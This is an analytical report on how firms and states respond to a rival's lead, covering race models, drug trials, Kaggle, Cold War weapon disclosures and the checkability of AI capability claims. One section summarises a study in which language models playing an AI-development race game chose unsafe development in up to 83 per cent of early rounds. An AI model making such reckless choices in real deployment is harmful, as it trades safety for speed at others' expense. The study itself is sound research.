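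Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, also found that a rival often doesn't affect how the eventual winner behaves. When they added uncertainty about the technology in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader worked harder than the follower, and efforts rose as the gap narrowed. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. One reason is that a leader in the second stage needs one more success to win, while the follower needs one just to catch up.

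The effect of the news therefore depends on what the follower believed before. A follower that thought it was level with the leader will probably ease off when it learns it is behind. But one that thought it was hopelessly behind may work harder when it learns the gap is small.

Followers can also respond by taking more risk. In the model in *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that isn't far behind stays in the race and gambles in the hope of catching up. In a different model, by Hörner (2004), firms invest most when they are either far ahead or sufficiently far behind, according to Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir in *Designing Dynamic Contests*. *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* found that firms trailing the leader in the disk drive industry innovated more. That is some evidence against discouragement, but the leaders may simply have had less reason to replace their own products.

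### Whether the goal is reachable

Bimpikis and colleagues study an organiser who decides what to tell two contestants about each other's progress, when the first stage of the contest may be impossible. Suppose a laboratory thinks the first-stage problem is equally likely to be solvable or impossible, and that a solvable one would take it a year on average. After a year without success, it should think there is a 27 per cent chance that the problem is solvable. Even with a 50 per cent chance of winning if the problem is solvable, continuing is worth only about 1.3 with the earlier payoffs, so the laboratory stops. If it then hears that a rival has solved the problem, and it still has a 35 per cent chance of winning, resuming is worth 3.5, so it starts again.

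When everyone already knows the goal is reachable, news of a lead only discourages rivals. Silence can discourage contestants too, because as time passes each assumes somebody else is ahead. Bimpikis and colleagues find that the organiser sometimes does best by announcing progress after a delay.

A rival's silence may suggest that the project is flawed. In Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti's model (*Negative results in science*, 2021), a firm that sees its rival holding back worries that the rival has privately found a problem, so it waits longer before investing. A rival's success can also reveal something about the prize. *Fighting for Lemons* shows that a competitor that loses an early round may infer that its rival values the prize highly, which can offset the discouragement of falling behind.

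### When second place pays

A follower is less likely to quit if finishing second is worth something. In the earlier example, a follower with a 25 per cent chance of winning quits. If the second firm to finish earned 1, continuing would be worth 3.25 and the follower would stay. But first place would then be worth only 9 more than second, so the follower would have slightly less reason to pay for extra speed. A large second prize can therefore keep many competitors in a race while giving them little reason to speed up.

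### How drug companies react to a rival's failure

Some of the best evidence on how firms respond to each other's results concerns failures. In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) studied 10,639 projects, each testing one drug for one disease, in phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Phase II is usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared how often firms abandoned projects in the two quarters after a rival's failure with how often they abandoned similar projects without such news.

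Firms became more than twice as likely to abandon a drug project when a rival's drug for the same disease, using the same biological mechanism, failed. They abandoned an average of 1.2 per cent of projects each quarter, so this implies a rate of about 2.5 per cent after such a failure. When the failed drug used the same mechanism against a different disease, firms became 18 per cent more likely to abandon their own. When it treated the same disease through a different mechanism, its failure had no effect on average, although it removed a competitor. Such a failure made firms more likely to continue only where there was little competition.

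These firms reacted more to what a result implied about the technology than to the change in competition. By the same reasoning, a rival's success might encourage them, but Krieger didn't measure that. The effects of success and failure may not be symmetrical, because a successful rival is also closer to taking the market. Projects in the final stage of trials responded less to every kind of news, as expected when a firm has already made most of its investment.

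### Contests with and without a leaderboard

Kaggle is an online platform where people compete to make the most accurate predictions from data. Its contests come closer to testing the effect of news of a lead, because a public leaderboard shows everyone's scores but not their methods. Rivals learn who is ahead but gain little technical knowledge. Lemus and Marshall (2020), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, used data from 57 contests to model when contestants quit, then simulated the same contests without a leaderboard. They estimated that the leaderboard increased the number of submissions by 21 per cent on average and the best score by 1.7 per cent. Most of the extra submissions came from stronger contestants.

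The leaderboard helped more in contests where strong players' scores varied widely and the leader therefore changed more often. This fits the theory that followers keep going when they have a real chance of overtaking. Lemus and Marshall also ran 44 student contests, with a public leaderboard in a randomly chosen half of them. The leaderboard again led to more submissions and better top scores.

But Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha (2019) predicted that a leaderboard would reduce effort and quality in contests with a fixed end date, and their laboratory experiment largely confirmed this. So the same kind of news can have opposite effects in fairly similar contests.

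### Experiments with an AI race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports an experiment on whether followers take more risks. It paired people online to play rival companies, and 340 completed the game. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which moved it forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After five rounds, the game had a one-in-five chance of ending each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

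Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Looking for other patterns, they found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. In a simple version of the analysis, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so.

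The evidence about falling behind is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again.

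The design also limits what the experiment can show about disclosure. Players always saw each other's progress, so there was no comparison group that lacked this information. They couldn't quit, so the experiment couldn't capture the main form of discouragement. And since only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback, a player who stayed behind risked nothing by choosing Unsafe.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026), a follow-up, used language models as players. The share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time in last place and 20 per cent when leading. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the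 model chose Unsafe less often in last place (50 per cent) than in the lead (63 per cent).

Pham and colleagues also tested how well another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. A model can therefore make choices that look like a reaction to falling behind without correctly tracking its position. These results are a reason to be cautious about using language models to simulate a race, and they provide little evidence about how companies behave.

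### OpenAI's fast-tracked chatbot

In late 2022, OpenAI learned that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later. Reuters attributed its account of the order to four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

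If the account is right, news of a rival's project can make a company move faster even when the rival, like Anthropic here, hasn't announced anything or claimed to be ahead. But two weeks is too short to develop such a product from scratch, so OpenAI must already have had most of what it needed. The news probably affected the launch date more than the research.

The case can't show how often companies react this way. Unnamed sources may misremember a decision or want it seen a certain way, and readers can't check what else influenced it. It is also unclear when OpenAI would have launched otherwise. Well-known cases are a biased sample too, because people remember reactions that had large consequences, such as ChatGPT and the American response to Sputnik. A company that hears of a rival's lead and quietly cancels a project is much less likely to make the news.

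### What AI developers are likely to do

Leading AI developers have good reasons to stay in the race when they hear that a rival is ahead, partly because they can overtake each other. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) recounts that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on a widely used index when it came out. A few days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place. A few days could be long enough to bring a launch forward, but not to train a new model in response. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep trained models in reserve for such occasions, but no public evidence confirms it.

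A company in second place can also make money at the moment. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the computing capacity to meet demand. When the leading supplier can't serve everyone, a slightly weaker competitor can still find customers. This could change if one company's AI became so capable that the others' products were worth little. Companies that expect this have more reason to hurry while they can still win.

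Developers already expect better models to be possible, so they probably learn less about feasibility from news of a lead than superconductor researchers did. The news matters more when a rival demonstrates an unfamiliar ability or reaches a known one far more cheaply. It could then change a company's research plans as well as its launch date.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the share of computing power that competing laboratories devote to research. If one laboratory cuts its share to the level that all would choose under a common rule, its rivals cut theirs only part of the way to that level. Their response depends on how the rewards are divided. The model supports the view that rivals take account of each other's pace, but its results depend on the assumption that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research.

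News of a lead seems more likely to spur the largest AI developers on than to make them quit, because they have the money to respond and a fair chance of overtaking the leader. A smaller developer that can't afford to catch up may well respond to the same news by giving up training the most advanced models.

Researchers could test this judgement with companies' internal records. They would need to know when each company learned of a rival's progress, and how its computing budget, hiring and launch schedule changed afterwards. They would have to include cases where nothing changed, and compare the periods after news with similar periods without it, much as Krieger did for drug trials. Surprise leaks would be especially useful, because companies usually choose when to announce their progress. Researchers could also run a new version of the AI-race experiment that hides the rival's progress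 from a randomly chosen half of the players and gives every player the option to quit.

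## Sputnik, nuclear tests and unveiled weapons

Governments have declassified many of their Cold War records, so historians can often compare what one side had with what the other believed and did next. Companies rarely let outsiders see how they reacted to a rival's progress. The Soviet Union hid its first atomic bomb, launched Sputnik openly, and exaggerated its bomber and missile strength. The United States admitted that it was working on stealth aircraft but left Soviet leaders to guess how far it had got.

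### The bomb the Soviet Union did not announce

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949 and said nothing about it. According to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of declassified documents on the test, Soviet leaders did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own nuclear work.

Until then, secrecy had worked well. American intelligence estimated that the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, and a CIA office repeated that estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the explosion. Other parts of the American government already had evidence that it was wrong. On 3 September, a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had collected radioactive dust on special filters. The detection network it belonged to had been running routinely only since the spring, and all 111 of its earlier alerts had natural causes. This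 time, laboratory analysis showed that the dust came from a recent plutonium explosion.

President Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September. Burr thinks Soviet leaders were probably stunned, because they didn't know that the United States could detect a test from so far away. They then got the reaction they had hoped to avoid. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on a hydrogen bomb, and in April NSC 68, a government report prompted partly by the Soviet test, called for a huge increase in military spending.

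After Truman's announcement, the Soviet government switched from hiding its progress to exaggerating it. It still didn't admit to a test, but it tried to give the impression that it had possessed the bomb since 1947. It had only a handful of usable weapons even at the end of 1951, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The American Air Force independently overestimated Soviet capabilities. In October 1949 its analysts estimated that Soviet bombers could already deliver atomic weapons to the north-western United States. They could tell from the radioactive dust that one bomb had worked, but not how many others existed.

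The bomb's clearest effect on Soviet policy was in Korea, where Burr reports that it emboldened Stalin to support the North's plan to invade the South. The bomb did not deter the United States from sending troops to stop the invasion.

### What a satellite launch proves

Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957, was very hard to fake. The satellite weighed 184 pounds, and radio operators around the world could pick up its signal as it passed overhead. A government can spend heavily on a rocket programme that doesn't work, but it can't put a satellite into orbit without a powerful rocket. The launch was therefore strong evidence that the Soviet Union had one.

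Sputnik was a much weaker signal of the ability to fight a nuclear war, because a country with poor guidance and a single rocket could have launched the satellite too. A satellite only has to stay in orbit, so a small error in its path may not matter. A missile's warhead has to survive its return through the atmosphere and land near its target, and an attacker needs many missiles ready to fire.

President Eisenhower made much the same point five days after the launch. In *The President's News Conference* (1957), he agreed that Sputnik proved the Soviet Union had very powerful rockets, but said that nobody could judge a missile's usefulness in war without knowing its accuracy. In August the Soviet Union had claimed that it had successfully tested an intercontinental missile and that the missile had come down in the target area. Eisenhower replied that "you can make target areas the size you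 please". The missile had flown the distance, but its dummy warhead had broken up on the way down.

Weak evidence can still justify a strong reaction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the launch Americans thought it 50 per cent likely that the Soviet Union had such a powerful rocket. If it did, there was a 30 per cent chance that it could also aim one accurately, and if it could, a 20 per cent chance that it would soon have a large force. The chance of a large, accurate force was then

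0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 3 per cent.

The launch resolves only the first question, so the chance rises to 6 per cent. Such a force is still unlikely. But if being unprepared would mean a loss of 50 and preparing would cost 2, preparing is worthwhile whenever the chance is above 4 per cent. Americans could therefore see that Sputnik proved little about missile forces and still have good reason to spend more on their own missiles.

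### How the United States reacted to Sputnik

Eisenhower hadn't treated satellites as a race. He had approved $22 million for an American satellite in 1955, and the budget had since grown to $110 million. He said nobody had ever asked for money to speed the project up, and that the Soviet satellite did not raise his fears for national security by "one iota". According to NASA, his administration was surprised by how concerned the public was.

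Time's *The Nation Turnabout* reported that within weeks of Sputnik's launch, Washington had dropped the idea that its missile and satellite programmes did not need to move faster. Eisenhower, who had told a reporter that he hadn't thought of appointing a White House science adviser, now appointed one with far-reaching powers. In 1958 Congress founded NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for more teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

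Soviet leaders were probably not trying to provoke the American response to Sputnik. Records of an October 1957 National Security Council meeting, published by NASA, show that CIA director Allen Dulles thought much of the propaganda about Sputnik was meant for poorer countries and the Middle East. The launch raised the Soviet Union's standing abroad. But the Soviet Union could not impress those countries without also alarming Americans, who had far more money to respond with.

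Sputnik also gave the United States an advantage Soviet leaders did not intend. The satellite passed over many countries, and none of them protested. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* quotes Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, telling Eisenhower on 8 October that the Russians had "done us a good turn" by establishing that satellites could cross borders freely. Eisenhower then asked about a satellite for reconnaissance.

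### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The Soviet Union had already misled the United States about its bombers. Mahnken (2020) recounts in *Selective Disclosure* that at the 1955 Aviation Day parade, the Soviet Air Force flew its few M-4 Bison bombers past in a way designed to make the fleet look much larger. In the usual version of the story, ten bombers flew over, turned round out of sight and came back with eight more, so observers counted 28.

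American intelligence then predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range bombers by the end of the decade. In 1956 Congress gave the Air Force over $900 million more than Eisenhower had asked for. That summer, American U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union, and their photographs showed far fewer bombers than the forecasts implied. The display had misled the Americans for about a year and encouraged them to buy more bombers.

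The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, made bolder claims about missiles. They were easy to believe after Sputnik, because anyone could verify that the Soviet Union had launched a satellite. In November 1959 he said that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. American politicians warned of a "missile gap", and an official estimate in early 1960 was that the Soviet Union would probably have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961.

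Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because the U-2 flights had found no large missile force, but he couldn't explain his doubts publicly without revealing the flights. The planes had also photographed only part of the Soviet Union, and the flights stopped after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 in May 1960. That August the United States recovered the first film from a reconnaissance satellite. The film covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. By September 1961, American intelligence had cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, fewer than the United States had.

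Khrushchev's bluff that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles gained him little and helped the United States extend its lead. In 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months, but they stayed. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the missile gap, and in March 1961 he asked Congress for money to speed up American missile programmes, months before the intelligence agencies made the final correction to their estimates of Soviet missiles.

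The United States then had to decide whether to reveal what it knew. In October 1961 a senior defence official said publicly that American nuclear forces were stronger than the Soviet Union's. In Mahnken's words, Kennedy had "called Nikita Khrushchev's bluff". A year later Khrushchev was secretly putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think he did so partly to make up for his shortage of long-range ones. If they are right, revealing the American lead helped prompt a dangerous attempt to catch up.

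### When to reveal a secret weapon

The Soviet Union lost no military advantage by showing Sputnik, which was not a secret weapon. The choice is harder for capabilities that depend on secrecy, like America's tracking of Soviet submarines. Green and Long (2020) give advice about such capabilities in *Conceal or Reveal?* and predict from it that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and the rival might be unable to counter it.

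An example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions work. Suppose a secret weapon is worth 10 to its owner, and revealing it would bring a political gain of 3. The expected loss from revealing it is 10, times the chance that the rival finds a countermeasure, times the share of the weapon's value that the owner couldn't replace. If the chance is 80 per cent and the owner has no substitute, the expected loss is 8, so the owner does better to keep the weapon secret. If a substitute would preserve 70 per cent of the value, the loss falls to 2.4 and the owner gains by revealing the weapon. If there is no substitute but the rival's chance of countering the weapon is only 20 per cent, the expected loss is 2 and the owner again gains by revealing it.

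Green and Long had earlier given an example of a capability kept secret and an example of one revealed. According to East German intelligence, in the early 1980s the United States developed an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, to disrupt the Soviet command system. The United States kept it secret because the Soviets could fairly easily have fixed the weaknesses it exploited. In 1983, however, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages that exposed Soviet lies about the incident. It had other ways to gather such intelligence, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive change to their communications.

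A rival may also copy a weapon instead of countering it. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) responded to Green and Long by raising the risk of technological diffusion, the spread of a technology to other countries. Diffusion could reverse the result in the example above. If revealing the weapon gave the rival a 20 per cent chance of building its own, and that would add 10 to the owner's loss, the expected loss from revealing it would rise by 2, and the owner would do better to keep quiet in all three cases. The two conditions would then have to include how easily others could copy the weapon, as well as how easily they could counter it.

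A state can reduce the risk of copying by showing what a weapon does but not how it works, as the United States did with stealth and as Holmes (2020) recommends in *Article Review 145*. For example, a navy could reveal that it can hit ships at a certain range but keep the details of the missile and its sensors secret. Some risk remains because rivals still learn that such a weapon is possible.

It also makes exaggeration easier, because outsiders can judge only by appearances. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who observed that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae in plain view on deck. American ships stored their missiles inside the hull, so they looked weaker even though they were better.

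### Provoking a rival on purpose

In most of the models of technology races, a leader wants its rival to invest less. Mahnken argues that a state may also reveal a weapon to make its rival spend money badly. The Soviet Union was a good target because its leaders cared a lot about defending their territory against air attack. Even after the arrival of intercontinental missiles, they spent about 15 per cent of the military budget on air defence.

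The B-1 bomber was an open programme from the start. Its designers meant it to fly into the Soviet Union at very low altitude, where radar had little time to spot it. President Carter cancelled it in 1977, President Reagan revived it in 1981, and the Air Force bought 100. American strategists expected the bomber to make the Soviet Union spend money on radar and missiles that could counter low-flying aircraft. In 1987 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, said that America's ability to get through Soviet defences had already forced Moscow to spend over $120 billion on strategic air defence. But Weinberger was defending his own budget, and the Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defence long before the B-1. The Soviet Union built a similar bomber, the Tu-160, whose design owed something to the American one, so the openness may have helped Soviet designers too.

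The evidence is better for some earlier aircraft. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile in response to American plans for very fast, high-flying aircraft such as the XB-70 bomber. The United States never deployed most of these aircraft and relied instead on low-flying bombers, which the two expensive Soviet weapons were poorly suited to stopping. The United States had not planned this outcome, but Mahnken suggests that states could produce it deliberately by showing off abandoned projects.

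The American stealth programme was secret, but the Soviet Union learned of the research from the American press in 1975, within a year of the first studies. In August 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, announced that the United States had a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly". He did so partly to protect President Carter from criticism over the B-1 bomber in an election year, and partly because the project would soon be too expensive to hide. But the Pentagon didn't reveal its first stealth aircraft, the F-117, until November 1988, five years after it entered service. It showed the B-2 stealth bomber to the public twelve days later.

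For eight years, the Soviet Union knew that the United States was working on stealth but not exactly what it had built. Mahnken reports that after the F-117 entered service, the Soviet air defence budget rose by 8 per cent a year. The United States had good reason to think the extra money would not help much. One of its spies was a leading Soviet radar engineer, and in 1985 American intelligence judged that Soviet defences would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least ten years.

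Secrecy still had drawbacks. It added perhaps 10 to 15 per cent to the cost of the B-2, and in 1986 Weinberger was reluctant to use the F-117 against Libya because doing so would have revealed the aircraft. Excessive secrecy can also leave an army unready to use its own weapon. In the 1860s, France developed an early machine gun so secretly that its soldiers had little chance to work out how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the war of 1870.

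Mahnken doubts that the United States could wear down China in the same way, because China's economy is much stronger than the Soviet Union's was. A leader that provokes a rival into spending more has to be sure the rival will waste the money.

### The Homing Overlay Experiment

The most disputed American demonstration was the Homing Overlay Experiment, a set of four missile defence tests in 1983 and 1984. In each test, an interceptor was meant to destroy a dummy warhead by flying into it. The first three interceptors missed. The fourth hit its target, which appeared to show that the United States might one day be able to shoot down Soviet missiles.

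In 1993 scientists who had worked on the project alleged that the fourth test was rigged to make the programme look like a success and secure money from Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*. Congress asked its investigators, the General Accounting Office, to look into the allegation, and their report, *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), confirmed a plan to deceive the Soviet Union. If the interceptor came close to the target but missed, the Army would set off an explosive on the target so that the miss looked like a hit. The plan was in place for the first two tests, but both interceptors missed by too much for the Army to use it. The Defense Department dropped the plan before the third test and never told Congress about it.

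The investigators concluded that the hit in the fourth test was real. The interceptor had steered itself with its own infrared sensor, and the collision had destroyed the target. However, the Army had made the target easier for the sensor to detect, and the Pentagon did not disclose this. The GAO thought the change was reasonable because nobody was sure how well the sensor would perform. The test was good evidence that an interceptor could steer into a target it could detect, but weaker evidence that it could hit a real warhead, which an enemy would not make easier to detect.

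It is unclear how much the test affected the Soviet Union. Mahnken quotes the Soviet ambassador to Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, who recalled that Soviet leaders thought American technology "had scored again" and took Reagan's statement about missile defence seriously. But Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, more than a year before the successful test. Soviet leaders already respected American technology, so the announcement alone may have worried them.

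The same respect made deception risky. One reason for dropping the plan was that Soviet leaders might discover the bluff and then doubt other American claims.

### Revealing weapons in a crisis

Demonstrations can be meant to influence an immediate decision as well as long-term spending. Evan Montgomery's *Signals of Strength* (2020) treats capability demonstrations as a way to influence how others see a country's military power. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024), Jensen and three co-authors at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examine when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. Using a formal model of an aggressor and a defender who don't know each other's true strength, they identify three situations in which revealing a weapon makes sense.

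In the first case, one side is much stronger than the other realises, and it reveals a new weapon instead of moving troops or ships. Suppose the rival would gain 100 by winning a war and lose 40 by fighting, whether or not it won. It will fight if it thinks its chance of winning is above 40 per cent. If its estimate starts at 60 per cent and seeing the weapon lowers it to 25 per cent, it backs down. If the two sides are more evenly matched, seeing the weapon might lower the estimate only to 50 per cent, and the rival still fights. This is why Jensen thinks the approach needs a large gap in strength. The rival also has to notice the weapon and understand what it means.

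The second situation arises when the two sides are about equal but one is taking a reckless gamble, perhaps because its leaders fear losing power at home. Jensen argues that unveiling a new weapon may remind them of the risks. But a leader who expects to lose power by backing down may gamble even after learning that the odds are worse. Jensen accepts that this tactic depends on detailed knowledge of the rival's leaders.

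In the third situation, a state reveals a weapon to make up for a poor performance elsewhere. Russia's difficulties in Ukraine, for example, have lowered NATO countries' opinion of its army. Jensen therefore thinks Russia is more likely than the United States to reveal new weapons in the coming years.

These results come from a model, and Jensen explains them with hypothetical crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea. Mahnken is much more doubtful about revealing weapons in a crisis, because by then the political reasons for fighting are probably too strong for a new weapon to outweigh. He thinks revealing them in peacetime is more likely to work. His view fits the earlier finding that news of a lead deters best before a rival has committed itself.

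### How often demonstrations deterred, provoked or misled

The Cold War cases show much more provocation than deterrence, and the rival did not leave the race in any of the eight. The United States clearly increased its efforts after the Soviet bomb test, the bomber fly-past, Sputnik and Khrushchev's missile claims. The Soviet Union built new weapons in response to America's high-speed aircraft, and probably spent more because of stealth. The effects of the B-1 and the Homing Overlay Experiment are harder to separate from what the Soviet Union would have done anyway.

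The fly-past and the missile claims misled the United States only until it had better photographs, and the Soviet Union then had to face the weapons that the Americans had bought in the meantime. The high-speed American aircraft misled the Soviet Union into building the wrong defences. This helped the United States more than the fly-past and the missile claims had helped the Soviet Union, but the United States had not intended it.

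Like the story of ChatGPT's launch, these well-known cases probably understate deterrence, which leaves less evidence. The two superpowers were also unusually hard to deter, since each thought that falling behind might threaten its survival and each could afford to respond.

Silence would not always have prevented a reaction. The United States responded to the Soviet bomb itself, which it would have discovered sooner or later. Sputnik is a better example of a display provoking a rival, because the Soviet Union chose to launch it, and American rocket scientists had known for months that the Soviets were working on a satellite but had not persuaded anyone to hurry.

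## Which claims about AI capability can be checked

Anyone with a suitable radio could confirm that Sputnik was in orbit. Few claims about AI are that easy to check. When a company announces a test score, outsiders may not know exactly which model took the test, how many tries it had or whether it had seen the questions before. The company could clear this up by releasing more information, but its rivals would see it too.

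The table lists seven kinds of evidence, roughly from the hardest to check to the easiest.

| Evidence | What an outsider can check | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|
| Executive statement | Almost nothing | What the company wants them to think |
| Selected demo | At most, that the system worked once | That the ability may be possible |
| Company-run benchmark | The questions, if they are public, but not how the company ran the test | Roughly how strong the model is, and at what |
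| Private test by an outside evaluator | The evaluator's record and conclusions, but little of the evidence | The conclusions, less any redactions |
| Public access | How the released model does on any question | The model's answers, which they can study and imitate |
| Downloadable weights | The same, on a copy the company can't change | The model itself, but not the full method of training it |
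| Machine-checked proof | That the result is correct | The mathematics, but very little about the model |

An executive's statement is cheap talk, and a written report may not be much more reliable. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 fact sheets that companies had filled in about AI systems they sold to American local governments. The form has 23 questions, including some on how the company tested the system. Companies often treated the form as marketing, and many answers lacked the detail a buyer would need.

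Outsiders can check many claims about a model's capability once it is released. If the public can use the model, anyone can test it with their own questions. If the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, can be downloaded, anyone with enough hardware can also be sure that every test uses the same version. The weights can't confirm how much the model cost to train, which was the subject of the dispute over DeepSeek. Releasing a model also doesn't show how good a company's unreleased models are, which may be what rivals in a race most want to know.

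In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider what companies should reveal about the models they use for their own research. They favour reporting benchmark scores, which would let outsiders spot sudden jumps in ability. Figures for computing power are more sensitive, because rivals who learned that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal use might feel they had to speed up their own AI-assisted research. Charnock and colleagues therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators or auditors in confidence.

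### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had scored 25.2 per cent on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. No earlier model had passed 2 per cent. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested the model itself and measured a score of about 10 per cent.

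Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or better supporting software. The two tests also used different sets of problems, 180 in OpenAI's case and 290 in Epoch AI's, but this difference probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2 per cent on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the 290 problems included those 180, the model would still have scored 16 per cent even if it had failed every added problem.

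The model had changed too. An OpenAI employee said that the released version was better suited to everyday use and faster answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on a different benchmark, said the released versions were smaller. The public never got to use the system that produced the score reported in the news. OpenAI had not made up that score. It had said in December that the result came from heavy use of computing power, and its chart also showed a lower score close to the one Epoch AI later found.

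OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI disclosed this only on the day of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems did not know. OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the material. In January 2025 Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open, and said it was holding back some problems from OpenAI so that it could check results independently.

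### Llama 4 and LMArena

The website LMArena ranks AI models by the votes of visitors, who ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. When Meta released its Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025, it advertised a score of 1,417 for one of them, Maverick, which put it in second place. Meta's announcement mentioned that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, but people could download only the standard version. LMArena later ranked the standard version 32nd.

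LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 study by Shivalika Singh, Yiyang Nan and colleagues, found that LMArena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best score inflates results even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves a version's score up or down by 10 points, the best score among 27 equally good versions will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points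 apart.

The salesman in Milgrom's model also shows only his most favourable facts, but his customers know how many facts he has in total. LMArena's readers didn't know how many versions a company had tried, so they couldn't tell how much to discount its score. LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, saying that any developer could test unreleased models and that its policy was public.

### What a machine-checked proof confirms

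In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. Roughly, the conjecture is that computing the permanent, a quantity similar to the determinant of a matrix, takes far more additions and multiplications than computing the determinant. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments.

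Anyone can download such a file and run Lean on it. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules, and it can list the assumptions the proof relies on. Somebody who knows the subject must still check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the claim. In Lean's main library, for example, any number divided by zero is zero, so a formal statement that involves division may differ slightly from the textbook version. The statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof.

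People can check a mathematical proof without access to the AI model that produced it. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, with a model that it has not released. GeekRadar, a technology news site, reported that the main result is proved in the proof assistant Lean, so mathematicians can confirm it.

Proofs of open problems also avoid the doubts about FrontierMath. A model can memorise the answer to a benchmark question, but not to a problem nobody had solved. And a company can't tune its model to pass with proofs that only look convincing, because Lean accepts only valid steps.

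Publishing a proof reveals the mathematics. When OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in October 2026. But OpenAI's proof contains little about how the company trained its model, so it helps mathematicians much more than rival AI developers. Rivals do learn that an AI system can solve such problems, which may encourage them, as news of a pending patent can.

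### What a proof leaves unconfirmed

The proof checker Lean can confirm a theorem, but the proof file doesn't show whether a model wrote it alone or with a lot of human help, or where the method came from. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a machine-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

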